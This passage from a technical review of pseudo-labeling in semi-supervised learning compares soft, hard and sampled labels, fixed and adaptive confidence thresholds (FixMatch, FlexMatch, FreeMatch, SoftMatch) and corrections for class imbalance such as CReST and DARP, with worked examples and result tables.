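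MixMatch used sharpened labels. Arazo and colleagues used soft labels and reported, without giving figures, that these outperformed hard labels in their tests. In 2020, FixMatch used hard labels again but kept only the confident ones. Outside image classification, the best evidence comes from speech recognition, where soft labels did worse than hard ones and sometimes failed completely.

A common kind of speech recognizer divides a recording into short slices and predicts a letter for each one, or a "blank" that stands for no letter. In *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues (2022) trained such a model on transcribed speech and about 860 hours of untranscribed speech, which the model continually relabeled during training. To make a hard label, they took the most probable letter or blank in each slice, then removed repetitions and blanks to leave a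 transcript. The model could spread that transcript over the slices in any way. With soft labels, it had to reproduce its earlier probabilities for each slice.

They also tested sampled labels, where the model draws each letter at random according to its probabilities. In the cat example, sampling would give the label "dog" 60% of the time and "cat" 40%. A single step would move the probability of "dog" to 0.69 or 0.45, whereas the soft label leaves it at 0.60. The table shows the percentage of words each version got wrong on a development set of difficult recordings.

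| Training labels | 100 hours transcribed | 10 hours transcribed |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcripts only | 17.9% | 58.4% |
| Hard pseudo-labels | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| Soft pseudo-labels | 9.0% | Training failed |
| Soft and hard combined | 8.3% | 19.8% |
| Sampled pseudo-labels | 8.0% | 18.5% |

With soft labels, the model collapsed: the blank gained probability in every slice until the model predicted nothing else. Likhomanenko and colleagues think that hard labels avoid this because a transcript ties the slices together. They also found that soft labels were stable when a separate teacher produced them, so the failure came from combining soft labels with a loop in which the model constantly relabels its own data. That loop was stable only when the labels were refreshed more slowly, and even then soft labels did not beat hard ones. Sampling labels worked about as well as using hard ones. *Continuous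 Pseudo-Labeling from the Start* (2022) used sampling to prevent collapse when self-training begins early with few transcripts, because the random draws keep some uncertainty in the labels.

Researchers still disagree about the best form for pseudo-labels. *Soft Self-labeling and Potts Relaxations for Weakly-Supervised Segmentation* (2025) argues that hard labels are inherently limited because they can't represent uncertainty about a pixel's class. Its method treats the soft labels and the network's predictions as two sets of variables in one loss, which guarantees that training converges. Using only human scribbles that label about 3% of the image, it sometimes outperformed ordinary training on fully labeled images. But the loss also encourages neighboring pixels to share a class, which adds information that plain self-training lacks, so the result can't be credited to soft labels alone.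 *Towards Robust Pseudo-Label Learning in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) treats how to encode a pseudo-label as a separate question from how to filter or weight it, so a better encoding could be combined with either.

Changing the form of a pseudo-label changes how strongly a mistake affects the network, but it does not show how many pseudo-labels are wrong. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) points out that people who can't judge the quality of their pseudo-labels may not know whether using them will help or hurt. It describes an earlier method, doubly robust self-training, whose loss adjusts to that quality. The method approximates training on true labels for the whole dataset when the pseudo-labels are accurate, and when they are inaccurate it approaches training on the human labels alone as the dataset grows.

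## Confidence thresholds and curricula, 2020 onward

Researchers use a confidence threshold to keep wrong pseudo-labels of any form out of training. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined a high threshold with consistency regularization, and many later methods change only the threshold.

### FixMatch

Each FixMatch training step uses 64 labeled images and 448 unlabeled ones. It handles the unlabeled images as follows:

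1. Make a lightly altered copy of each image by shifting it slightly and, on most datasets, flipping it half the time.
2. Run the network on that copy. If the highest class probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes a hard pseudo-label. Otherwise, skip the image in this step.
3. Make a heavily altered copy of the same image, using randomly chosen changes to its colors, contrast or angle and blanking out a square.
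4. Train the network to predict the pseudo-label from the heavily altered copy.

The loss is

L = (average loss on human labels) + λ × (1/n) Σ 1[max q ≥ τ] × (−ln p(ŷ))

n is the number of unlabeled images in the batch, q is the prediction for the lightly altered copy, ŷ is the most probable class in q, and p(ŷ) is the probability the network gives that class for the heavily altered copy. The bracket equals 1 if the confidence reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.95 on most datasets.

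The sum is divided by n, which also counts the skipped images, so if only 5% of the images pass, the pseudo-labels have little weight. Lee had to raise their weight slowly by hand. Sohn and colleagues found this unnecessary, perhaps because few predictions pass early in training and more pass as the network improves.

FixMatch labels an image using a lightly altered copy and trains on a heavily altered one. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.97 on the first copy and 0.50 on the second. Ordinary self-training would train on the first prediction, where the derivative of the loss with respect to the dog score is −0.03. FixMatch trains on the second, where it is −0.50. If the image shows a dog, the network learns to recognize it in a form it had found difficult. If the image shows a cat, the gradient reinforcing the mistake is about 17 times as large as in ordinary self-training,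 so a wrong label can do more harm.

The heavy alterations are essential. When Sohn and colleagues used light alterations for both copies, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45% and then, despite the confidence threshold, fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. When they used heavy alterations for the labeling copy too, training diverged early, and when they left that copy unaltered, the network overfitted its own labels.

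The table shows test error on CIFAR-10, averaged over five random choices of the labeled images. ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch, also uses heavy alterations.

| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only, heavily altered | 64.5% | 41.9% | 13.6% |
| Mean Teacher | not run | 32.3% | 9.2% |
| MixMatch | 47.5% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| ReMixMatch | 19.1% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
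| FixMatch | 11.4% | 5.1% | 4.3% |

FixMatch's lead over ReMixMatch is large only with 40 labels, where the results also vary most. With the same 40 labeled images and five random seeds, FixMatch's error ranged from 5.5% to 13.3%. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, ReMixMatch had a lower error, 44.3% against FixMatch's 50.0%. Sohn and colleagues reduced FixMatch's error to 40.1% by adding a step that pushes the predicted class proportions toward those of the labeled set.

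FixMatch also reports results on CIFAR-10 with one labeled image per class. Across four random choices of labeled images, with four runs on each, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. The researchers then chose the labeled images by how typical they were of their class. Median accuracy was 78% with the most typical images, while training failed with the least typical ones, leaving accuracy at 10%. Ranking the images required models trained on every label, so this was a test rather than a practical way to choose them. All these runs used the same confidence threshold, which could not compensate for labeled images that misrepresented their classes.

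### The number of labels against their correctness

Raising the confidence threshold makes the accepted pseudo-labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Sohn and colleagues measured both effects at the end of training on CIFAR-10, using a single set of 250 labeled examples.

| Threshold | Unlabeled images used | Wrong labels among those used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
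| 0.50 | 100.0% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.90 | 99.2% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.97 | 96.4% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 removes about 15 wrong labels per 1,000 unlabeled images, but also about 45 correct ones, and the network's error rises slightly. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.25 adds about 30 wrong labels per 1,000 images and no correct ones, because the network is then less accurate overall. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity.

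The table supports this only at the low end. Between 0.75 and 0.99 the errors differ by less than 0.3 points, and in the main experiments with 250 labels, the standard deviation across labeled sets was at least that large. Even a threshold of 0.25, which removes nothing by the end of training, gave an error of 6.4%, well below MixMatch's 11.1%. Most of FixMatch's advantage over MixMatch therefore probably came from the heavy alterations. Settings unrelated to pseudo-labels also mattered more than the threshold. A weight decay ten times too large or too small could raise the error by ten points or more.

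Sohn and colleagues also tried sharpened labels in place of hard ones. With a confidence threshold, the sharpening temperature made no significant difference, so they kept hard labels, which have no temperature to tune.

The best threshold also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet with a tenth of the labels, Sohn and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 and got a top-1 error of 28.5%, about 2.7 points lower than Unsupervised Data Augmentation. Researchers have since tried to replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts itself.

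### Curriculum Labeling

FixMatch fixes the cutoff and lets the number of accepted images vary. Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Labeling*, did the reverse. Each round of their method labels a fixed share of the unlabeled images, the most confident ones first, and the share grows until the rounds have used them all. With steps of 20 points, round r accepts an image of confidence c if

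c ≥ P(100 − 20r)

where P(k) is the kth percentile of confidence over the unlabeled images. With 10,000 unlabeled images, the first round accepts 2,000, the second 4,000 and the fifth all 10,000.

The rule depends only on the order of the predictions by confidence. If a network is overconfident but ranks its predictions sensibly, the first round accepts the same 2,000 images whether the cutoff is 0.70 or 0.999. But the last round also accepts the images the network is least sure of, so the share of wrong labels in that round equals the network's error rate on the unlabeled data. The schedule works only if the earlier rounds have made the network accurate by then.

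Before each round, Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues discard the network's weights and train a new network, which they say avoids concept drift. The new network has none of the old one's confidence in a wrong label. If a cat is mislabeled "dog" but most similar images are labeled "cat", the new network may learn "cat" for this image too and correct the label in the next round. A restart gives less protection against errors that share a pattern, since Kamabattula and colleagues found that a network learns those as early as it learns correct labels. The old network's wrong labels also remain in the training set for one more round.

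Curriculum Labeling reached 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and 68.9% on ImageNet with 10% of the labels. FixMatch reached 95.7% and 71.5%, though the two groups used different code. Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues revisited the older cycle of labeling and retraining, which they thought researchers had abandoned in favor of consistency regularization, and their results made it competitive again. They credit the combination of the curriculum and restarting the model each round, which requires a complete training run every time. They also report that the method withstands unlabeled images from unknown classes better than competing methods.

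*Revisiting Self-Training with Regularized Pseudo-Labeling for Tabular Data* (2023) describes the same schedule for tabular data, with 20% of the examples in the first round and 20 percentage points more in each later round. Its classifiers also start from scratch in every round, with the stated aim of limiting confirmation bias.

### FlexMatch's threshold for each class

A single threshold treats every class alike, although a network learns some classes sooner than others. If it is often 97% sure of ships but rarely more than 80% sure of cats, a threshold of 0.95 supplies many ship labels and hardly any cat labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, kept the rest of FixMatch and gave each class its own threshold:

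threshold for class c = 0.95 × M(β(c)), with β(c) = n(c) / max n and M(x) = x / (2 − x)

Here n(c) is the number of unlabeled images whose latest prediction above 0.95 was class c, and max n is the largest such count. If ships have the largest count, 4,000, while dogs have 3,600 and cats 2,000, the threshold stays at 0.95 for ships and falls to 0.78 for dogs and 0.32 for cats. The function M makes the thresholds change slowly while a class has few confident predictions and faster once it has many. The rule adds almost no computation because the counts come from predictions that FixMatch already makes.

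Early in training, these counts are unreliable, because the network may assign most images to one class simply as a result of its random starting weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide by the number of images that have never had a confident prediction whenever that number is larger than max n. Suppose there are 50,000 unlabeled images and 1,000 have had a confident prediction, 600 of them as "dog". β for dogs is then 600/49,000, and the threshold is about 0.006. With ten classes, the highest probability is at least 0.10, so the method accepts every label. FlexMatch therefore begins with almost no threshold and raises it as training proceeds. Curriculum Labeling does the opposite, although Zhang and colleagues also call their rule a curriculum.

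The table shows the test error of both methods, implemented in the same code and averaged over three runs. STL-10 contains larger photographs, and some of its unlabeled images come from unknown classes.

| Dataset and number of human labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.4% | 39.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 22.2% | 21.9% |
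| STL-10, 40 | 36.0% | 29.2% |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| SVHN, 40 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 2.0% | 6.7% |

These are the lowest errors at any point in each run, so they are all somewhat optimistic. FlexMatch helped most with four labels per class and hardly at all with many. It also reached FixMatch's final accuracy in less than a fifth of the training time. The same rule lowered the error of ordinary pseudo-labeling, which does not use heavily altered images, only from 74.6% to 73.7% on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels.

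On the house numbers of SVHN, FlexMatch more than tripled the error with 1,000 labels. The rule takes a low count as a sign that the network has not yet learned the class, which is reasonable only when the unlabeled set contains about equally many images of each class. Some digits are more common than others in SVHN. A digit a third as common as the most frequent one would have a threshold of about 0.19 even if the network recognized it perfectly. The method would then accept nearly every doubtful image the network assigned to that digit. This probably explains part of the loss. (The skew that a single fixed threshold causes between classes is a separate problem.)

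### FreeMatch and SoftMatch

FlexMatch still needs someone to choose the 0.95. FreeMatch and SoftMatch, both published in 2023, derive the cutoff from the network's own confidence. FreeMatch keeps a running average τₜ of confidence on the unlabeled images and scales it for each class:

τₜ = m τₜ₋₁ + (1 − m) × (average confidence in the current batch)

threshold for class c = τₜ × a(c) / max a

The number m is slightly below 1, and a(c) is a running average of the probability that the network gives class c. If τₜ is 0.80 and the network's average probability is 0.12 for dogs, the highest of any class, and 0.09 for cats, the threshold is 0.80 for dogs and 0.60 for cats. τₜ is low early in training, when the network is unsure, and rises as the network becomes more confident.

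SoftMatch gives each pseudo-label a weight w instead of accepting or rejecting it:

w = 1 if c ≥ μ, and w = exp(−(c − μ)² / 2σ²) otherwise

Here c is the confidence, and μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of confidence over the unlabeled images. With μ = 0.90 and σ = 0.10, a label at 0.95 has a weight of 1, a label at 0.80 has 0.61, and a label at 0.60 has 0.01. No label is discarded, but those with confidence far below the mean get very little weight.

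*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* includes a recent comparison of the threshold rules, based on the test error of pretrained networks averaged over three runs. TissueMNIST is a set of microscope images of kidney cells.

| Dataset and number of human labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 53.2% | 42.7% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 200 | 31.6% | 27.1% | 21.4% |
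| STL-10, 40 | 18.8% | 14.1% | 12.8% |
| STL-10, 100 | 6.0% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| TissueMNIST, 100 | 55.1% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
| TissueMNIST, 200 | 53.2% | 54.5% | 53.8% |

The adaptive rules were clearly better on CIFAR-100 with one or two labels per class and on STL-10 with four. In the other three settings, the fixed threshold had the lowest error, but the differences were about the size of the variation between runs.

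### A strict threshold under a strong teacher

FlexMatch and FreeMatch lower the threshold because a weak network is often right when it is unsure, so a high cutoff discards correct labels. *CW-BASS v2* (Tarubinga, 2026) tested whether this still holds for a strong teacher, using segmentation on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, with 183 labeled images and roughly 10,000 unlabeled ones. The network used DINOv2, a large image encoder pretrained without labels, and a moving-average teacher supplied the pseudo-labels.

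Tarubinga compared a fixed threshold of 0.95 with five adaptive rules. The dynamic rule sets one cutoff from the teacher's average confidence, and a variant adds a minimum that rises with that average. The per-class rule balances each class's estimated errors against the number of pixels it would lose. The table shows the teacher's highest mean intersection over union, in percent, in each of three runs.

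| Rule | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 86.2 ± 1.8 |
| Dynamic | 84.1 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.4 ± 0.2 |
| Per class | 84.1 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 83.8 ± 0.4 |
| SoftMatch | 83.3 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 83.0 ± 0.7 |
| Dynamic with a minimum | 82.3 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 81.9 ± 0.6 |
| FreeMatch | 79.1 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 79.4 ± 0.5 |

The fixed threshold had the best average, and two of its three runs did better than any adaptive run. The third stalled and finished below the dynamic rule's run with the same seed. With only three runs per rule, the fixed threshold's lead was statistically significant over FreeMatch and the dynamic rule with a minimum, but not over the other three rules.

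The fixed and adaptive rules also differed in more than the threshold. The fixed rule used the loss from UniMatch V2, an existing method that trains on two heavily altered copies of each unlabeled image, while the adaptive rules shared a different loss. Two of the adaptive rules also set aside 5% of the labeled images. Tarubinga estimates from separate tests that these differences explain about 1.2 points of the gap of 3.3 to 5.1 points, but did not test the effect of the second copy. The five adaptive rules are easier to compare with one another because they share a loss. Their averages differ by five points, so the choice of rule can matter a lot.

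Tarubinga traces the failure of the adaptive rules to the teacher's confidence, which was at least 0.95 on 98% of pixels. The dynamic rule's cutoff is

0.6 / (1 + e^(−0.5(c̄ − 0.5)))

where c̄ is the average confidence. It cannot exceed 0.34 even when c̄ is 1. By the eighth epoch this rule was accepting more than 99% of pixels. Very few pixels had a confidence between 0.34 and 0.95, and the teacher's errors were concentrated there, so the additional labels were disproportionately wrong. Raising the rule's constants did not close the gap as long as the rule kept some room to adapt.

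The adaptive runs also peaked early. In the run that Tarubinga examined most closely, the per-class rule reached its best score at epoch 4 and then lost 6.1 points, while the fixed threshold kept improving until epoch 42. The per-class rule also did not help the six hardest classes, which it was meant to help. Its average score on them was 58.6, compared with 59.2 for the dynamic rule.

The fixed threshold did not do better on every dataset. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the rules scored within 0.7 points of one another. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, the dynamic rule with a minimum scored 50.6 and the fixed threshold 49.1, in a single run each. All the teachers were DINOv2 models, so the results might differ with another pretrained encoder. They still rule out the general claim that a threshold should loosen whenever a class has low confidence, because low confidence may mean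 that the teacher is wrong.

### Recovering rejected images

If the rejected labels are often wrong, a method could correct them before using them. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* describes an add-on, Boundary Refinement and Correction, that leaves a method's threshold unchanged and works only on the images it rejects. Many of these lie near the boundary between two classes, where a label would tell the network most about the boundary's position. A small correction network works as follows:

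1. For each rejected image, it takes the main network's features and predicted probabilities, and outputs a corrected soft label and a score for how useful that label would be.
2. The images with the highest scores return to training with their corrected labels.
3. At intervals, a trial copy of the main network takes one step on corrected labels for low-confidence images. Its loss on the human-labeled images and the confident unlabeled ones shows whether the step helped.
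4. The correction network updates itself to lower that loss, and learns to give a high score to corrections that point in a helpful direction.

The feedback in the third step resembles that of Meta Pseudo Labels, but it applies only to images that the threshold has excluded.

The add-on lowered the average error in all 30 combinations of five methods and six settings, by 1.5 points on average. The largest drop was five points, on CIFAR-100 with 100 labels. On STL-10 with 100 labels, the average drop was only 0.4 points. Many of the individual drops are smaller than the variation between the three runs, but an improvement in all 30 cases is unlikely to be chance.

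A test of the add-on's parts was consistent with Tarubinga's finding about low-confidence labels. When the add-on returned the selected images to training with their original pseudo-labels, the error was higher than without the add-on. Correcting the labels of randomly chosen images kept part of the gain. With FreeMatch on 100 labels, the error was 38.1% without the add-on, 36.6% with randomly chosen images and 34.9% with the full version.

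### Errors above the threshold

A confidence threshold cannot remove errors that the model makes with high confidence. In Tarubinga's experiment on Pascal VOC, a threshold of 0.95 still admitted 63% of the teacher's errors. With FixMatch, about 34 of every 1,000 unlabeled images had a wrong label that passed the same threshold. If the network misclassified unlabeled images as often as test images, about 48 per 1,000, then around 70% of its errors passed.

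Raising the threshold further has diminishing returns, since the model's confidence in a wrong label that just passes at 0.95 may rise to 0.99 after a few epochs of training on it. Adaptive thresholds do not help with these errors because even at their strictest, when confidence is high, they accept the most confident predictions. The add-on for rejected images does not apply to accepted ones, and it treats confident pseudo-labels as reliable when evaluating a correction, so confident errors can also influence the corrections.

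Confident predictions are wrong more often on some datasets than on others. On human-labeled images outside the training set, Tarubinga found that about 98% of predictions with confidence above 0.95 were right on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, but only 89% on ADE20K, where the fixed threshold no longer performed best. Tarubinga therefore proposes measuring this accuracy first and using the fixed threshold if it is at least 95%, and otherwise the adaptive one, which gives less confident labels less weight. This method would have picked the right rule for all six teachers tested, but Tarubinga checked it only after their training had finished.

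Estimating the error rate of confident predictions requires human labels that the network has not trained on. One ADE20K teacher's confident predictions appeared to be 98.4% accurate on its labeled training images, compared with 89.3% on new ones. A threshold that loosens whenever the estimated error rate falls can therefore loosen without any improvement on new images if the estimate comes from training images. According to Tarubinga, who did not run the published code, this weakness affects ENCORE, a 2025 segmentation method that adjusts its per-class thresholds using feedback from training. Setting labels aside avoids the problem, but 5% of the 183 labeled Pascal VOC images is only about nine, which Tarubinga considers too few to distinguish 98% accuracy from 89%.

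## Amplification of class imbalance, 2020 onward

Wrong pseudo-labels that pass the confidence threshold do the most damage when some classes are much rarer than others. A classifier trained mostly on examples of common classes tends to favor those classes when it is unsure. Its pseudo-labels are then more imbalanced than the true labels, and the next classifier trains on them.

### One round with a rare class

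Suppose an unlabeled set holds 900 examples of a common class and 100 of a rare one. The classifier's recall, the share of a class's examples it labels correctly, is 99% on the common class and 50% on the rare one.

| | Labeled "common" | Labeled "rare" |
|---|---|---|
| 900 common examples | 891 | 9 |
| 100 rare examples | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 941 | 59 |

The true class ratio is 9 to 1, but the pseudo-label ratio is 16 to 1. Overall accuracy hides the problem because it is 94.1%, while balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, is only 74.5%. Most experiments on imbalance therefore report balanced accuracy or the equivalent, accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each class.

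The next classifier is more biased toward the common class for two reasons. Fifty rare examples are now labeled common, so it learns to associate their features with that class. Its predictions also depend on how often each class occurs in training. Suppose an example's features are 12 times as likely in the rare class as in the common one. With the true class ratio of 9 to 1, the odds are 12 to 9 in favor of "rare". With the pseudo-label ratio of 16 to 1, they are 16 to 12 in favor of "common". If recall on the rare class falls to 40% as a result, the next round has only 49 rare labels, and the ratio of common to rare labels passes 19 to 1.

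In *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*, Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020) trained MixMatch on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 150 times as many images as the smallest. In the pseudo-labels, the ratio was 1,046 to 1. On the rare classes, the semi-supervised methods they tried often did worse than training on the human labels alone.

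### CReST: keep the rare labels, thin out the common ones

In the example above, the classifier finds only half of the rare class, but 50 of its 59 rare labels are right. *CReST* (Wei, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in FixMatch. The paper used a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images in the largest class and 50 in the smallest. A tenth of the images had human labels, including five in the smallest class. FixMatch recognized 98.5% of the largest class and only 8.4% of the smallest, but 97.7% of its predictions of the smallest class were right.

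That precision is probably too high for the unlabeled set, because it was measured on a balanced test set. In the 900/100 example, a balanced test set of 100 images per class would have 50 rare images and one common image labeled "rare", a precision of 98%. The unlabeled set has nine times as many common images as rare ones, so the precision there is 85%. Rare labels may still be more accurate than common ones, but by a smaller margin than on the test set.

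CReST uses these labels in repeated rounds:

1. Train a semi-supervised method such as FixMatch on the labeled and unlabeled images.
2. Predict a class for every unlabeled image.
3. Keep a share of the predictions for each class, the most confident first, with the largest share for the rarest class.
4. Add the kept images to the human-labeled set and train again.

With the classes sorted from largest to smallest, the share for class l out of L is

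μ(l) = (N(L + 1 − l) / N(1))^α

where N(l) is the number of human labels in class l. The rule gives the largest class a share based on the size of the smallest class, and the other way around. In the 900/100 example, with α = 1/3 and human labels in the same 9 to 1 proportions, CReST keeps all 59 rare labels and 48% of the common ones, about 452. The ratio in the added set falls from 16 to 1 to less than 8 to 1.

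With a class imbalance of 100 to 1, CReST raised FixMatch's accuracy from 67.3% to 74.8% over five splits of the data, with equal numbers of training steps. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.2% at 50 to 1, and from 59.7% to 63.4% at 200 to 1. The gain was largest at 100 to 1, the setting on which Wei and colleagues had tuned α. Adding CReST to MixMatch at that setting raised accuracy only from 60.4% to 60.5%, which they attribute mainly to having time for only three rounds.

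At α = 0, CReST keeps every prediction and becomes ordinary self-training, which did not improve with repeated rounds. At α = 1, CReST overcorrected. Between the tenth round and the last, recall on the smallest class rose from 55.0% to 71.1% but fell on seven of the other nine classes, and overall accuracy dropped by 3.0 points.

### Adjusting the labels to known proportions

Distribution alignment, which ReMixMatch introduced for balanced data, changes the predictions themselves. It keeps a running average of the model's predictions on unlabeled images and compares it with a target, normally the class proportions among the human labels:

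adjusted prediction ∝ prediction × (target proportion / average prediction)

The method then rescales the result to add up to 1. Suppose the average prediction is 94.1% "common" and 5.9% "rare", and the target is 90% and 10%. An image that the model rates 60% "common" and 40% "rare" becomes 46% and 54%, so its pseudo-label switches to "rare". Every image with that prediction switches too, including those that really are common. The correction fixes the overall class proportions, but it helps individual labels only to the extent that the model assigns higher "rare" probabilities to images that really are rare.

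CReST+, a variant by Wei and colleagues, also flattens the target by raising each proportion to a power t and rescaling. At t = 0.5, a target of 90/10 becomes 75/25. Flattening too early mislabels images from common classes as rare ones and reduces the precision that CReST depends on, so CReST+ gradually lowers t from 1 to 0.5 over its rounds. The table shows recall on one split of the 100 to 1 data.

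| Class | FixMatch | CReST | CReST+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 98.7% | 97.7% | 93.8% |
| Second smallest | 8.9% | 47.0% | 60.3% |
| Smallest | 7.2% | 47.9% | 70.8% |
| Average of all ten | 64.9% | 75.0% | 79.6% |

With CReST+, the four largest classes lost between 1.8 and 6.6 points and the other six gained. Much of the improvement did not require repeated rounds. Over five splits, FixMatch with alignment to a flattened target (t = 0.5) and no extra rounds reached 73.6%, compared with 74.8% for CReST and 78.1% for CReST+.

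Wei and colleagues also tested a naturally skewed dataset, made by merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones. The largest class, "mammal", has 277,601 training images and the smallest, "butterfly", has 969. With a tenth of the labels, average recall was 65.8% for FixMatch, 67.7% for CReST and 73.7% for CReST+, compared with 75.8% when training on all the true labels.

#### DARP

The method of Kim and colleagues, DARP, makes the class totals match the target exactly while changing the predictions as little as possible. It minimizes

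Σ w(m) × KL(new label m ‖ original label m)

subject to the new labels adding up to the target number of images in each class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The weight w(m) is one divided by the entropy of the original label, so moving a confident label costs more.

The solution multiplies each class's probability by a factor that is the same for all images, raised to the power of the label's entropy. If the factor for "rare" is 2 and that for "common" is 1, a label of 40% "rare" becomes 52%, and a label of 3% "rare" becomes only 3.3%. Without the entropy term, 3% would become 5.8%. DARP finds the factors by alternating between making each label add up to 1 and making each class reach its total. Ten such steps were enough. DARP also deletes small probabilities before refining the labels, and it starts only after 40% of training because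 the earliest pseudo-labels are too poor to refine.

When labeled and unlabeled data had the same 100 to 1 imbalance, DARP raised FixMatch's accuracy from 71.5% to 75.5%. Wei and colleagues later ran their methods on the same data and got 75.7% with CReST and 77.4% with CReST+.

### When the assumed proportions are wrong

Both kinds of adjustment require knowing how common each class is in the unlabeled data. The human labels show this only if people labeled a random sample of that data. Someone who photographs and labels whatever is convenient may have 100 times as many labeled images of cats as of horses, even if the unlabeled images contain equal numbers of each.

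Kim and colleagues tested such cases on CIFAR-10. The labeled images always had a class imbalance of 100 to 1. The unlabeled images had the same imbalance, no imbalance, or the reverse imbalance, in which the rarest labeled class was the most common. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Method | Same imbalance | No imbalance | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 58.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
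| FixMatch | 71.5% | 68.9% | 65.5% |
| ReMixMatch, assuming the labels' proportions | 73.8% | 48.3% | 49.0% |
| ReMixMatch, estimating the proportions | not run | 85.0% | 75.3% |
| ReMixMatch with DARP | 75.8% | 89.7% | 80.1% |

Aligning pseudo-labels to the wrong class proportions was worse than using no unlabeled data. The unlabeled set was balanced, with 3,000 images in each of ten classes. A target ratio of 100 to 1 between the largest and smallest classes would give the smallest only about 121 labels, so matching it exactly would mislabel at least 2,879 images of that class.

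To estimate the true proportions, Kim and colleagues set aside ten human-labeled images per class, trained a separate classifier on the rest, and measured how often it confused each class with each other one. They then worked backward from the predictions on the unlabeled set. In the 900/100 example, the classifier gives 59 rare labels. If it recognizes 50% of rare examples and mislabels 1% of common ones, the number of rare examples x satisfies

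0.50x + 0.01(1,000 − x) = 59

which gives x = 100, the right answer. But ten images are a small sample. If the classifier happened to recognize four of the ten rare ones, the estimate would be 126, and with six it would be 83. The method also assumes that the classifier confuses classes in the same way on both sets, which fails if the unlabeled images look different. An error of this size is still much smaller than the error of assuming 100 to 1 for a balanced set, and the accuracies with estimated proportions show that rough estimates were good enough here.

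### Skew from balanced data

Pseudo-labels can be imbalanced even when every class is equally common. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class and a balanced unlabeled set. Its pseudo-labels were highly imbalanced, especially early in training, and the imbalance persisted. They also found imbalanced pseudo-labels from CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions and can classify without task-specific labels. On ImageNet's balanced training set, CLIP assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times as many as the class contains.

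Researchers trace much of this imbalance to classes that resemble each other. For example, FixMatch often labeled ships as planes, which made "plane" too common among its labels and "ship" too rare. In CLIP, the ten classes predicted least often usually had close neighbors, meaning other classes with similar average features, while the ten predicted most often did not. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't necessarily help, and with CLIP it could make the distribution more skewed.

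Their correction, DebiasPL, subtracts a term from each class's raw score before choosing the pseudo-label:

adjusted score = score − λ ln p̂

Here p̂ is a running average of the probability the model gives the class, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose p̂ is 0.15 for planes and 0.05 for ships, and an image scores 2.0 for "plane" and 1.5 for "ship". With λ = 1, the adjusted scores are 3.9 and 4.5, so the label becomes "ship". At λ = 1 this is the same as distribution alignment with an even target, although DebiasPL doesn't require the true proportions. A smaller λ corrects only part of the skew, which helps if some of the skew is real.

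DebiasPL also adds λ ln p̂ to each raw score before computing the loss on the unlabeled images. The network's ship score must then lead its plane score by an extra 1.1 to reach the same loss on a ship label. Wang and colleagues report that the full method improved on the previous best accuracy by 26% on ImageNet with 0.2% of the labels, and by 9% for classification with no labels.

### Classes that start strong gain more

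A class can fall behind simply because it is hard to recognize. In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) tracked each class's accuracy while training MixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class. Accuracy on automobiles was high from the beginning and kept improving, while accuracy on dogs stayed near its low starting point. When the researchers cut five of the ten classes to 12 labels each, accuracy on dogs fell during training.

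A class's pseudo-labels are only as accurate as the first model is on that class. If the first model labels 90% of automobiles correctly, training on its labels mostly reinforces correct predictions. If it labels 40% of dogs correctly, consistency regularization trains the model to predict the same wrong class for altered copies of most dog images.

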